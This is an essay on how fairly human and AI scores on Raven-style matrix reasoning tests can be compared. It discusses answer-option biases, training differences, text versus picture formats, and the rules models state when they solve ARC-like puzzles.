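Each wrong option in RAVEN differs from the correct answer in only one attribute, so each rule eliminates just a few options. In I-RAVEN, the balanced set, each rule eliminates half of the remaining options. Someone who works out only some of the rules is therefore more likely to guess correctly on I-RAVEN, and people might score above the 84.4% they reached on RAVEN. Some models did score higher on I-RAVEN, including WReN, an early network that scores options separately (23.8%, up from 14.7% on RAVEN), and SCL (95.0%, up from 91.6%).

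The closest evidence about people comes from a different set of puzzles, the matrix reasoning item bank, or MaRs-IB. Chierchia, Fuhrmann and colleagues (2019), in *The matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, gave each puzzle four answer options and made two versions of the distractors. In the minimal-difference version, the distractors are variations of the correct answer, so people could in theory find it from the options alone. The paired-difference version prevents this, but the correct answer may stand out to someone who has worked out only some of its attributes. Chierchia and colleagues note that four options are too few to avoid both problems when three or more attributes vary. (Eight options are enough for three attributes, as I-RAVEN shows.)

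One study of 659 people aged 11 to 33 found no significant difference in accuracy between versions of the puzzles with different distractors (wrong answer options). Zorowitz, Chierchia and colleagues (2023), in *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)*, later gave 1,501 American adults 16 puzzles each online. They found that the minimal-difference distractors, which can give away the answer, lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points for a person of average ability.

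The later result deserves more weight. In the original study, everyone got the puzzles in the same order and had eight minutes for the whole set, so few people reached the later puzzles. Zorowitz and colleagues spread the puzzles and distractor types evenly across participants and collected about 62 answers to each version of every puzzle.

The version that contained the clue was harder, which suggests that most people did not exploit it. Any help they got from it was much smaller than the extra difficulty of distractors that closely resembled the answer. This fits the calculation in the table above and suggests that RAVEN's options may have lowered the human baseline. But Zorowitz and colleagues compared two imperfect sets of options, and some of the 20-point difference may come from correct answers that stood out in the paired-difference version. Their participants also had only 30 seconds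 per puzzle, which may have left little time to look for patterns among the options.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The most direct check is to give people the context-blind test, showing them the eight options from a RAVEN item without the matrix and asking which is most likely to be correct. If 400 people each judged one set, random guessing would average 12.5%, with a margin of error of about three points. A score of 30% would show that many people notice the clue without training. A longer version with feedback after each answer would show how quickly people learn to use the clue.

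Success on this test would not prove that people use the clue when they can see the matrix. To find out, researchers could randomly assign students to solve the same matrices with either RAVEN's or I-RAVEN's options, much as Becker and colleagues did with other answer formats. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, 100 students per group would give a margin of error of about four points for the difference between the groups' average scores. The models should answer the same items in both versions.

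Equal human scores on the two versions would still be ambiguous, because some students might gain from the clue in RAVEN while others lose as much to its more tempting distractors. Researchers could separate these effects by including some items in which the majority is wrong. For example, they could keep the eight options with the large grey pentagon but change the matrix so that it calls for a large grey square. Option C would then be correct, but following the majority would still lead to D. People who chose D much more often than the other options that share as many features with C would probably be following the majority. The same applies to a model, including a general-purpose one that receives the whole item in a single image and can compare the options.

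Comparing a model with people on I-RAVEN requires human scores on I-RAVEN itself. If people scored 84%, a model that scored 95% would lead by 11 points. If the balanced answer options raised the human score to 90%, the lead would be only 5 points.

If people had to construct the answer, as in some of the tests described earlier, they could not find it by counting or elimination. Some models can generate an answer too, but the existing 84.4% could not serve as the baseline for that format.

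## Whether people and models take the same test

A person and a model can answer the same matrix items, with the same answer options, under very different conditions. A student in a baseline study has usually seen one or two practice items and works from pictures on a screen. A neural network may have trained on 42,000 similar puzzles. A general-purpose model may receive a written description instead of the picture and write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. A difference in scores may come from the ability to find rules or from one of these conditions.

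### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics to this problem. Noam Chomsky separated competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with that knowledge. English speakers sometimes say "swimmed", and they lose track of sentences with too many nested clauses. These mistakes come from slips and limited memory, so they don't show that the speakers don't know the grammar.

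Psychologists who study infants and animals face the same problem. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know objects fall or only that they have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants an object that seemed to float, the infants stared at it longer than at an object resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. Better tests can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing competence than the failure to speak.

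Firestone calls comparisons that allow for such obstacles "species-fair" and wants researchers to use them when testing machines. One way is to give the machine a human limitation. Changes too small for people to notice can make a network mistake a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of the networks, and the changes that still fooled the networks also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.

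Researchers can also place a machine's limitation on people. Some networks label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone had people choose from the same kind of list, their choices matched the networks' more often than chance.

Comparing people and models sometimes requires different materials for each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Networks' accuracy seemed to decline gradually on patches that researchers had selected in experiments on people. When Funke and colleagues selected patches for the networks, they found a similarly sharp drop.

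Firestone cites judging whether two shapes are the same as an example of a difference between people and models that remains when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on such problems, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one problem that people learn from about six examples, the best network was not significantly above chance after a million examples. Blurry human vision can't explain this gap, since people did better. The answer format can't explain it either, since people and networks chose between the same two answers.

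But even this result depended on the networks' earlier training. In an experiment described in TechTalks' *Computer vision*, Funke and colleagues used a larger network that had already learned from other images, and it did well on same-different problems after 28,000 examples. The original failure was therefore weaker evidence of a basic difference than it seemed, although Firestone had limited the conclusion to the kinds of network that Kim and colleagues tested, and 28,000 examples is still far more than six.

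### Thousands of training items against a few practice items

A person who spent 30 seconds on each of RAVEN's 42,000 training items would need 350 hours, or almost nine 40-hour weeks. The 1.2 million training items in one regime of PGM would take 10,000 hours, or nearly five years of 40-hour weeks. More training data can make a large difference. Małkiński and Mańdziuk give the example of ARNe, a network that scored only 19.7% on RAVEN but improved substantially when its designers made the dataset five times larger.

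Barrett and colleagues concluded that their models were solving a very different problem from the one people face in a Raven-style test. Their PGM dataset shows the size of the difference, because most of its regimes test models on something left out of training. The table gives the accuracy of WReN, their best network, on new items like those in training and on each regime's test items.

| Regime | What is new in the test items | Items like those in training | Test items |
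|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing except the particular items | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | Colours and sizes between the familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Held-out triple pairs | Combinations of familiar rules | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | Combinations of attributes that have rules | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Held-out triples | Some rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Extrapolation | Colours or sizes beyond the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |
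| Held-out line-type | Any rule about the type of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape-colour | Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

The network performed fairly well on values between those in its training data, and kept some of its accuracy on new combinations of familiar rules. Its accuracy was close to the chance level of 12.5% when a rule applied to an unfamiliar attribute or range. Barrett and colleagues warn that the regimes may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the drop within each row is more informative than a comparison between rows.

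A model can score high on familiar kinds of items and still do poorly on unfamiliar ones. MLRN, a later network that extends WReN, scored 98.0% in the neutral regime, far above WReN's 62.6%. But it scored 57.8% in interpolation and 14.9% in extrapolation, both lower than WReN's scores. If researchers had compared only its neutral score with the roughly 80% that experienced people could reach in Barrett and colleagues' informal trials, MLRN would have seemed clearly better than people. Yet 15 of the 32 methods and training set-ups in Małkiński and Mańdziuk's table of PGM results have a score only for the neutral regime.

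Firestone's distinction makes these failures harder to interpret. Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may have failed at extrapolation because it could not perceive values it had not seen in training. If so, it may have learned what a progression is but been unable to register the new shades and sizes. This explanation works less well for the colour of shapes. The network had seen shapes in every shade during training, but their colours always stayed fixed or varied at random, so training on more than a million items had in effect taught it to ignore shape colour.

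People have had no such training. Barrett and colleagues think that someone who can apply a rule to the colour of lines could almost certainly apply it to the colour of shapes. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and they accept that people have limits too. A person who understands XOR for colours may not know what it would mean for sizes. An experiment could give people practice items in which only lines follow colour rules, then test them on shapes. People would probably manage after a few practice items, but after several thousand they too might have learned to ignore the colour of shapes.

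Extra guidance helped WReN on only some of these tests. When Barrett and colleagues also trained it to name the relations, objects and attributes in each item, its score rose from 62.6% to 76.9% in the neutral regime and from 41.9% to 56.3% on new pairs of rules. In extrapolation, its score fell slightly, from 17.2% to 15.5%. The guidance also makes the comparison with people less equal, because nobody explains the rules to people who take Raven's test.

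*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) found similar drops with I-RAVEN. Li removed every training item that used the progression rule, then tested models on that rule. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, worked from text descriptions of the panels and solved 92.6% of items with familiar rules and 47.0% of those with the omitted rule. When Li removed arithmetic rules as well, the two figures were 93.4% and 31.5%. In that second experiment, CoPINet, which works from pictures, solved 72.8% of items with familiar rules and 16.1% of those with omitted rules.

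The 47.0% may also overstate how well the transformer could handle the new rule. I-RAVEN's options vary in three attributes, so a solver that works out two and guesses the third will be right half the time. In the layout with a single figure, the transformer predicted 96.9% of the individual parts of the answer correctly but chose the right option for only 45.3% of items.

### A lifetime of visual experience

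One reply to the objection that training is unequal is that people also come to the test with plenty of training. By adulthood they have spent years comparing objects, noticing what changes and continuing patterns. According to TechTalks, Funke and colleagues consider it unfair to compare a network trained on few examples with a visual system that has already had this preparation. They suggest that a human visual system learning from scratch might also need more examples for same-different problems than for spatial ones.

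This is a good objection to treating the number of examples as a measure of how fast people and networks learn, but a weaker defence of the usual accuracy comparison. A network tested on RAVEN has usually trained on 42,000 puzzles, with answers, from the same program that produced the test, so it has to transfer very little. Everyday experience doesn't give people that kind of practice. They have to apply what they know to an unfamiliar kind of problem, which is much of what Raven wanted to measure.

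General-purpose models come closer to the human situation, since they can attempt a matrix after broad training on other material. But researchers can't be sure that such a model hasn't seen the puzzles before. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) point out in *I-RAVEN-X* that the RAVEN and I-RAVEN test items are available online with their solutions, so they may have been in the models' training data.

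### The NeuroCognition study

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models on a set of tasks called NeuroCognition, without giving them solved examples. One part used matrix puzzles in picture and text form. The picture puzzles were the 140 RAVEN items mentioned earlier, each presented as a single image of the matrix and all eight options. The text puzzles were 200 new items with a string of characters in every cell.

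The strings follow their own rules. A row might contain 7K, 4RT and 9BQX, where one rule makes each string a character longer than the one before and another requires every string to begin with a digit. Other rules concern alphabetical order or whether the number of vowels is even. The solver chooses the missing string from eight options in one version and has to write it in the other.

Nine people, aged 18 to 31, attempted 15 text items in each version. They could take notes but not use AI or search the internet. They came from an open call for participants. Their education ranged from high school to a doctorate, and they reported moderate familiarity with cognitive tests. None of them did the picture items.

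| | Text, with options | Text, without options | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43.0% | 44.4% | 81.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.0% | 60.5% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.0% | 38.5% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 69.0% | 55.5% | 10.0% |

The models' picture scores in the table are averages over the seven layouts. Among the other models, Qwen3-VL scored highest on pictures at 49.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 40.0%. The human picture score comes from the original RAVEN study. The survey's 84.4% is probably more accurate, since it fits the scores for the seven layouts, but even the lower human score is 32 points above the best model's.

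The text result is much less certain. With options, the nine people's scores had a standard deviation of 16.7 points, so the standard error of their mean is 16.7 / √9, or about 5.6 points. For a group this small, the 95% margin is about 2.3 standard errors, or 13 points, which gives an interval of roughly 30% to 56%. GPT-5's score of 54.0% is inside that interval and has its own margin of about seven points. Without options, the human interval is about 30% to 58%, and GPT-5's 60.5% is just above it.

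These intervals account for the sampling of people but not of the 15 items, which may have been harder or easier than the models' 200. Haznitrama and colleagues say that the top models match or exceed people on text. The data support this for these participants but don't show whether GPT-5 would beat young adults in general. Grok 4 Fast's lead is clearer, since its score of 69.0% with options is 13 points above the top of the human interval.

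### What the change from pictures to text changes

People did much better on pictures than on text, and the models did the opposite. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with pictures comes from the models, not the task. The models' reasoning gives this some support, because they sometimes described visual features that were not there.

But the picture and text tests differ in more than format. The text test's rules about vowels and character order have no equivalent in RAVEN, and people may have found those rules hard rather than the text format. Different people also took the two tests. A cleaner experiment would describe the RAVEN items in words, then give both versions to people and models.

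All the models in Li's comparison worked on items from I-RAVEN. In the first experiment, the transformer given text descriptions scored 92.6% on familiar rules, while the two networks given pictures scored 58.5% and 56.9%. The models also differed in design, so the use of text may not explain the whole gap.

Whether text is a fair substitute for pictures depends on the purpose of the comparison. Firestone allows different materials for different solvers, just as psychologists might reward a child with stickers and an adult with money. If the question is whether a model can find a rule, it seems reasonable to give it text so that poor vision doesn't get in the way. But Camposampiero and colleagues note that a text description typically assumes perfect perception and removes the need to filter out irrelevant features. People who take the picture test have to decide for themselves that the size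 of a shape matters and its angle does not. A model should have to do the same if the claim is about visual reasoning as a whole.

People and models found different layouts hard, which is another sign that the models had trouble with the pictures. People did about equally well with two figures side by side and with one figure above the other. GPT-5 solved one of 20 side-by-side items and eight of 20 items with one figure above the other, though the same kinds of rule apply in both layouts. The 3×3 grid was the hardest layout for people, but Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL did at least as well on it as on any other. With 20 items per layout, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

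### Picture results since NeuroCognition

Newer models have replaced the ones in this study. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video unrelated to the RAVEN matrix dataset, lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro among the year's releases, and newer models have come out since. On ARC-AGI-2, Haznitrama and colleagues list 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 9.9% for GPT-5. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8%.

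In the study, scores on the RAVEN pictures correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, so the newer models may well do better on the pictures too. However, the correlation comes from only six models and falls to about 0.65 without Gemini 3 Pro.

Some later evidence also suggests that abstract questions remain comparatively hard for models. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026), a November study of visual reasoning in Turkish, found that models did much better on visual puzzles than on abstract questions of the type used in IQ tests. This result compares two kinds of question and does not show that current models score below people on matrices. The 49.3% for Qwen3-VL is best read as what models could do in late 2025.

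### Removing the answer options

Removing the options from the text puzzles raised GPT-5's score by 6.5 points, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 17.5 and Grok 4 Fast's by 13.5. Each model attempted 200 items once in each version. If the two scores had independent errors, the margin for each difference would be nearly 10 points. The two falls are larger than that, but GPT-5's rise could be chance. (Using the same items in both versions probably makes the true margin somewhat smaller.)

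The models also differed in whether they could reason before answering, which may matter more than the options. Haznitrama and colleagues left reasoning on for GPT-5 but switched it off for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast, because both tended to use up their permitted output before reaching an answer. In a separate experiment with four models, switching off reasoning raised accuracy when there were options and had mixed effects when there were none. Claude may therefore have lost more than GPT-5 because it had to write the string without working it out first.

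Guessing accounts for part of Claude's drop in score without answer options. If it could construct 38.5% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, it would score about 46% with options. It scored 56.0%, so the options also helped it in some other way, much as they helped the students in Becker and colleagues' experiment. By the same calculation, the nine people should have scored about 51% with options, but they scored 43.0%, which may be chance with so few people. Some did better with options and others without, although everyone preferred having them.

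The two versions also define a correct answer differently. Without options, any string that satisfied the puzzle's stored rules counted as correct, whereas the students in Becker and colleagues' study had to build exactly the right figure. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) describes a newer set of visual puzzles that tests both choosing and producing an answer, with software that checks the images a model generates. With human scores in both formats, researchers could test whether people and models gain equally from the options.

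### Notes, memory and time

The people in the study could use notes on the text matrices, and their instructions included no time limit. Models with reasoning switched on could write up to about 30,000 or 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per item. Both allowances are generous, but they are hard to compare because people get tired over a long session, while models run out of tokens.

Haznitrama and colleagues handled one such difference particularly well in the other parts of NeuroCognition. In their version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver matches cards by a hidden rule, such as colour or number, which changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses needed to get five correct in a row, so higher is better. Models always see a record of their earlier guesses, but people normally have to remember theirs, so the researchers tested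 11 people both with and without the record.

| Version | People without a record | GPT-5 | People with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.815 | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Text, hard | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Pictures, easy | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.855 |
| Pictures, hard | 0.737 | 0.794 | 0.813 |

In all four versions, GPT-5 scored higher than people working from memory and lower than the same people when they could see the record. With a group of 11, the differences are too small to establish a ranking, but they show that letting people see the record can change who appears to do better. Scores from memory are the right comparison for a claim about doing the test in the ordinary way. If the claim is about noticing and applying rules, it is fairer to use scores with the record, because the people and the model then both have it.

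In another test, solvers searched boxes for hidden tokens and lost points for opening boxes that could not contain one. The record raised people's average from 0.900 to 0.981. On the hard version with pictures only, GPT-5 scored 0.631, well below people with or without the record. It scored 0.989 when text accompanied the pictures. The text contained no new information about the boxes, so GPT-5 seems to have scored low on the pictures more because it had trouble reading them than because it could not plan the search.

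### Longer rows and larger numbers

Camposampiero and colleagues designed I-RAVEN-X to test whether models can apply the rules to puzzles larger than the usual ones. It is a text version of I-RAVEN's simplest layout, with one figure in each panel. Rows have ten panels instead of three, and an attribute can take up to 1,000 values instead of about ten. A model that has memorised typical RAVEN items, rather than understood the rules, should have difficulty with these longer rows and larger numbers.

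The table compares I-RAVEN with the 1,000-value version. The last two columns give the share of arithmetic-rule attributes that the model predicted correctly.

| Model | Prompts per item | I-RAVEN | I-RAVEN-X | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN | Arithmetic, I-RAVEN-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 93.2% | 76.6% | 73.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 74.8% | 74.0% | 27.2% | 1.1% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 1 | 92.6% | 80.6% | 86.1% | 60.1% |
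| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 80.6% | 82.8% | 74.8% | 65.8% |

The newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. They kept most of their accuracy, even on arithmetic, where GPT-4 almost completely failed. GPT-4 still scored 74% to 77% overall, so total accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model has learned each rule.

The first two rows also show the value of extra attempts and help with organising the problem. With seven prompts, GPT-4 received the whole item each time, and its most common answer was scored. With 21, it considered each attribute separately, so it didn't have to handle several rules at once, and its score on I-RAVEN rose by 18 points. The most comparable human figure is 95.4%, for items with the same layout in the original RAVEN. GPT-4 was therefore 20 points behind people with seven prompts and two points behind with 21.

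Camposampiero and colleagues then altered the descriptions to imitate imperfect vision. They added up to ten irrelevant attributes with random values, and replaced definite values with probabilities, so that the correct value might have a 51% chance and its neighbours the rest. With all ten irrelevant attributes, o3-mini (at medium effort) fell from 81.0% to 69.8% and DeepSeek R1 from 82.8% to 77.0%. With uncertain values alone, o3-mini scored 75.6% and R1 scored 63.0%. With both changes, they scored 17.0% and about 23%, not far above chance.

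Poor arithmetic does not seem to explain the collapse. Both models still predicted more than 40% of the arithmetic attributes correctly, only a little less than with the irrelevant attributes alone. Camposampiero and colleagues suggest that the long prompts may have confused the models, or that the models can't keep track of several uncertain possibilities at once. Both models date from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

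The study compares models with each other rather than with people, and a human baseline for these puzzles would be hard to design. Nobody can distinguish 1,000 shades of grey by eye, so people, like the models, would need the shades as numbers. Adding those numbers across rows of ten panels would strain people's memory and patience, a problem the models largely avoid by writing out their reasoning. Researchers could test people with and without a calculator and paper and report both scores, much as Haznitrama and colleagues ran their test with and without the record of earlier guesses.

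## When equal scores reflect different abilities

A person and a model can take the same matrix test under equal conditions, get the same score and still differ in what else they can do. A student who solves hard matrices will probably also do well on verbal analogies and unfamiliar mathematics problems, because these abilities go together in people. They may not go together in a model, and its matrix score alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

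### Why a test can be valid for people but not for machines

The correlations between Raven's test and other measures come from studies of people, who have similar brains and learn in broadly similar ways. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, point out that researchers who give human tests to language models commonly assume, without verification, that the tests measure the same abilities in the models as in people.

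Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute makes a similar argument in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her keynote at a 2025 machine-learning conference. Tests for people rest on assumptions about human limits. Nobody has read most of the internet, so a person who solves an unusual problem has probably reasoned it out. For a model, the problem may have been in its training data, or the model may have pieced together an answer from similar problems. It may also have found an accidental clue, as networks did in the answer options of the original RAVEN.

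One of Mitchell's examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans gave correct answers even when his trainer was away, and an official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was reading small changes in the questioner's expression that showed him when to stop tapping. Correct answers that would be good evidence of arithmetic ability in a schoolchild were therefore not good evidence of it in Hans.

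Researchers could check whether abilities are correlated in machines by giving many tests to many models. Van der Maas, Snoek and Stevenson (2021), in *How much intelligence is there in artificial intelligence?*, suggest something similar for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program with hundreds of thousands of versions that differ in design and training. If versions that were good at endgames also tended to be good at speed chess, the scores might yield a general factor like Spearman's *g*. That factor could have a single cause, such as computing speed, or merely summarize many separate strengths.

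Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between models' scores on RAVEN pictures and on ARC-AGI-2. The correlation comes from a small number of models, and it may only show that newer and larger models do better at most things.

### The case for judging by results

On another view, a system that consistently succeeds at varied tasks has the ability, however it gets its answers. Van der Maas and colleagues cite the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who argued in 1973 that a single system able to solve a diverse set of intelligence-test problems would count as intelligent. The variety makes this persuasive, because a trick that works on matrices is unlikely to work on verbal analogies and number series too. Each new kind of task the system solves makes it harder to explain its success as a collection of tricks.

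AI did not meet Newell's standard in 2021. Between them, programs could solve many kinds of intelligence test, but most could solve only one. One model built on a successful Raven-style solver scored near chance on Bongard problems, which require finding a feature that one group of pictures shares and another group lacks. General-purpose models have since come much closer to the standard, because the same model can now attempt matrices, ARC puzzles, card sorting and video games.

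A method can differ from the human one and still work well. The chess program Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, which no person could do, and it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But differences in method can show up in unusual positions. Van der Maas and colleagues give an example in which human players quickly see that black's extra pieces are useless because black has no way to make progress, while the best programs rated black as far ahead.

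The method therefore matters to a claim about ability when it affects which new problems the solver can handle. It matters even more to the claim that a model reasons as people do. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, accept that success across many related tasks strengthens that claim, but like Yang and Kunda, they argue that similar behaviour does not by itself show that the mechanism is the same. A model can match people's average score while failing in the conditions that an experiment was designed to test.

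### GPT-3 and the Digit Matrices

A dispute about GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, illustrates these arguments. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) introduced the Digit Matrices, a text version of Raven's matrices in which each cell contains one or more digits. In a simple problem, the rows might be 2 3 4, 3 4 5, and 4 5 followed by a blank, so the answer is 6. Harder problems apply a different rule to each digit position in a cell, or use logical rules such as OR.

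Without any worked examples, GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students from the University of California, Los Angeles, on every type of problem, both when it chose from options and when it wrote the answer itself. The best student got everything right. The puzzles were new, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers.

Webb and colleagues took GPT-3's success as evidence that it had acquired the core abilities behind analogy, because verbal, visual and mathematical analogy scores correlate highly in people. Hodel and West reject this inference because the correlations come from people. But Webb and colleagues also had direct evidence from other tasks. GPT-3 beat the students' average on analogies between strings of letters and did about as well as people on most sets of verbal analogies, although it was clearly worse at recognising analogies between stories.

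Two solvers who both score 70% may fail on different problems, and their overall scores would not show it. Across 32 subtypes of Digit Matrices, the correlation between GPT-3's accuracy and the students' was 0.39, so one set of scores accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the other. For letter strings, the correlation was 0.70.

The same features made Digit Matrices harder for both students and GPT-3, but affected GPT-3 much more. In some logic problems, matching digits are in the same position in each cell, while in others they are not. Misalignment multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.52 for students and 0.06 for GPT-3. If both had solved 80% of the aligned problems, students would have solved about 68% of the misaligned ones and GPT-3 about 19%. Part of this gap may be a statistical artifact, because pooling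 people of different ability makes such an effect look smaller than it is for each person.

Even a close match in error patterns can have more than one explanation. Webb and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have developed mechanisms like those behind human analogy. Hodel and West reply that GPT-3 may do worse on complex problems because people also find them hard and so have written fewer solutions for it to learn from. A large mismatch is more informative because it means the two solvers probably work differently.

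### What altered items add

An altered item differs from the original in some feature that should not matter, but requires the same reasoning. If accuracy falls, the solver's method probably depended on that feature. Researchers must also test people on the altered items, because the change may have made the problem harder for everyone.

In a typical original letter-string problem, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver has to change *ijkl* in the same way, to *ijkm*. Hodel and West altered these problems by putting the alphabet in a random order, which they showed to the solver, and making the rule skip a letter. The 121 students they tested still did well, but GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It kept most of its accuracy on the other two, which require only removing or rearranging letters that are already there.

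Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the altered problems test counting as well as analogy, because the solver has to track each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models count badly. They gave similar problems to GPT-4, a later model, with and without the ability to write and run code. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it used code to look up letter positions, and significantly worse without code.

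GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 with code usually reasoned at length first, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the code. The version with code also attempted only 120 problems, which gives its overall score a margin of error of up to nine points. Even so, GPT-4 could solve the problems under better conditions, and memorised answers cannot easily explain that.

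Webb and colleagues add that they see no particular reason to expect abilities that go together in people to do so in an artificial system. This is a reasonable defence of a model that is good at analogies and bad at counting. But it also weakens their original argument, which used human correlations to infer a core capacity for analogy from success on Digit Matrices. The evidence for that capacity then has to come from the model's own performance on varied tasks.

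Later in 2024, Lewis and Mitchell's *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* altered the Digit Matrices themselves. One version moved the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random cell, and another replaced the digits with symbols. The study tested 301 people online and two later models, and both groups had to produce the answer rather than choose it.

| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
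|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored almost ten points higher than people on the original problems, but 29 points lower when the blank was in a different position. Trouble with counting does not obviously explain this reversal, and GPT-4 understood the format well enough to say where the blank was in all nine trials.

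GPT-4 may have had trouble filling a gap in the middle of a text. A language model can continue the pattern when the blank comes last, but when the blank comes earlier, it also has to use the text that follows. GPT-4 also had to answer as briefly as possible in this experiment. Lewis and Mitchell showed that its ability was fragile under these conditions, but they did not test longer reasoning or models trained for it, so we don't know whether GPT-4's performance would have recovered with time to reason.

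The stable scores with symbols suggest that the models were not relying on familiar number sequences. However, the symbol version left out progression problems, which were among the harder ones, because symbols have no natural order. Leaving them out should have raised the scores a little, so switching to symbols may have slightly hurt both people and models.

A single altered experiment rarely settles such a dispute. Mitchell's essay describes a similar dispute about infants. In 2007, researchers reported that infants preferred a puppet that helped another climb a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, infants preferred the puppet that pushed. The original study's first author replied with new experiments in 2015, and in 2024 a study across 37 laboratories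 found no significant preference for the helper.

### What stated rules add

A third check is to ask solvers what rule they used. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles like those in ARC but simpler. It has 480 tasks, 30 for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In one task, the solver has to remove only the top and bottom objects from a grid.

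The researchers tested OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt per task and had to give both the completed grid and the rule behind it. The models received the grids either as text, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9, or as images. In some runs, they could also write and run Python code. The human data came from an earlier study in which people recruited online saw pictures and drew their answers. The table gives the share of correct grids, with the models set to medium reasoning effort.

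| | Text | Text with code | Pictures | Pictures with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

With text and no code, o3 scored four points above people, about the size of its margin of error. Claude scored 60.2%, but would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, such as those with commas between the rows. o3 and perhaps Claude were therefore about as accurate as people.

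Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the examples in the puzzle but uses something else. A wrong rule does not fit the examples. The next table covers only correct grids. The models' results come from the text version with code, and people's results come from the picture version.

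| | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The share was 32% when o3 worked without code, the setting in which it had outscored people. A correct ARC answer is hard to guess cell by cell, but a solver can still reach it through a wrong rule. In one task about horizontal and vertical shapes, the answer was almost certainly one of two lines, so a solver that had not understood the rule would still be right about half the time.

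### An unintended rule at work

One ConceptARC task shows a row of colours, and the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if just one qualified. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the correct answer on the test grid. The invented rows below show how the two rules can agree on some rows and give different answers on others.

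| Row of colours | Numbers the model sees | Middle colour | Answer by Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, grey, orange | 2 5 7 | Grey | Grey |
| Blue, red, blue | 1 2 1 | Red | Red |
| Grey, red, orange | 5 2 7 | Red | Grey |

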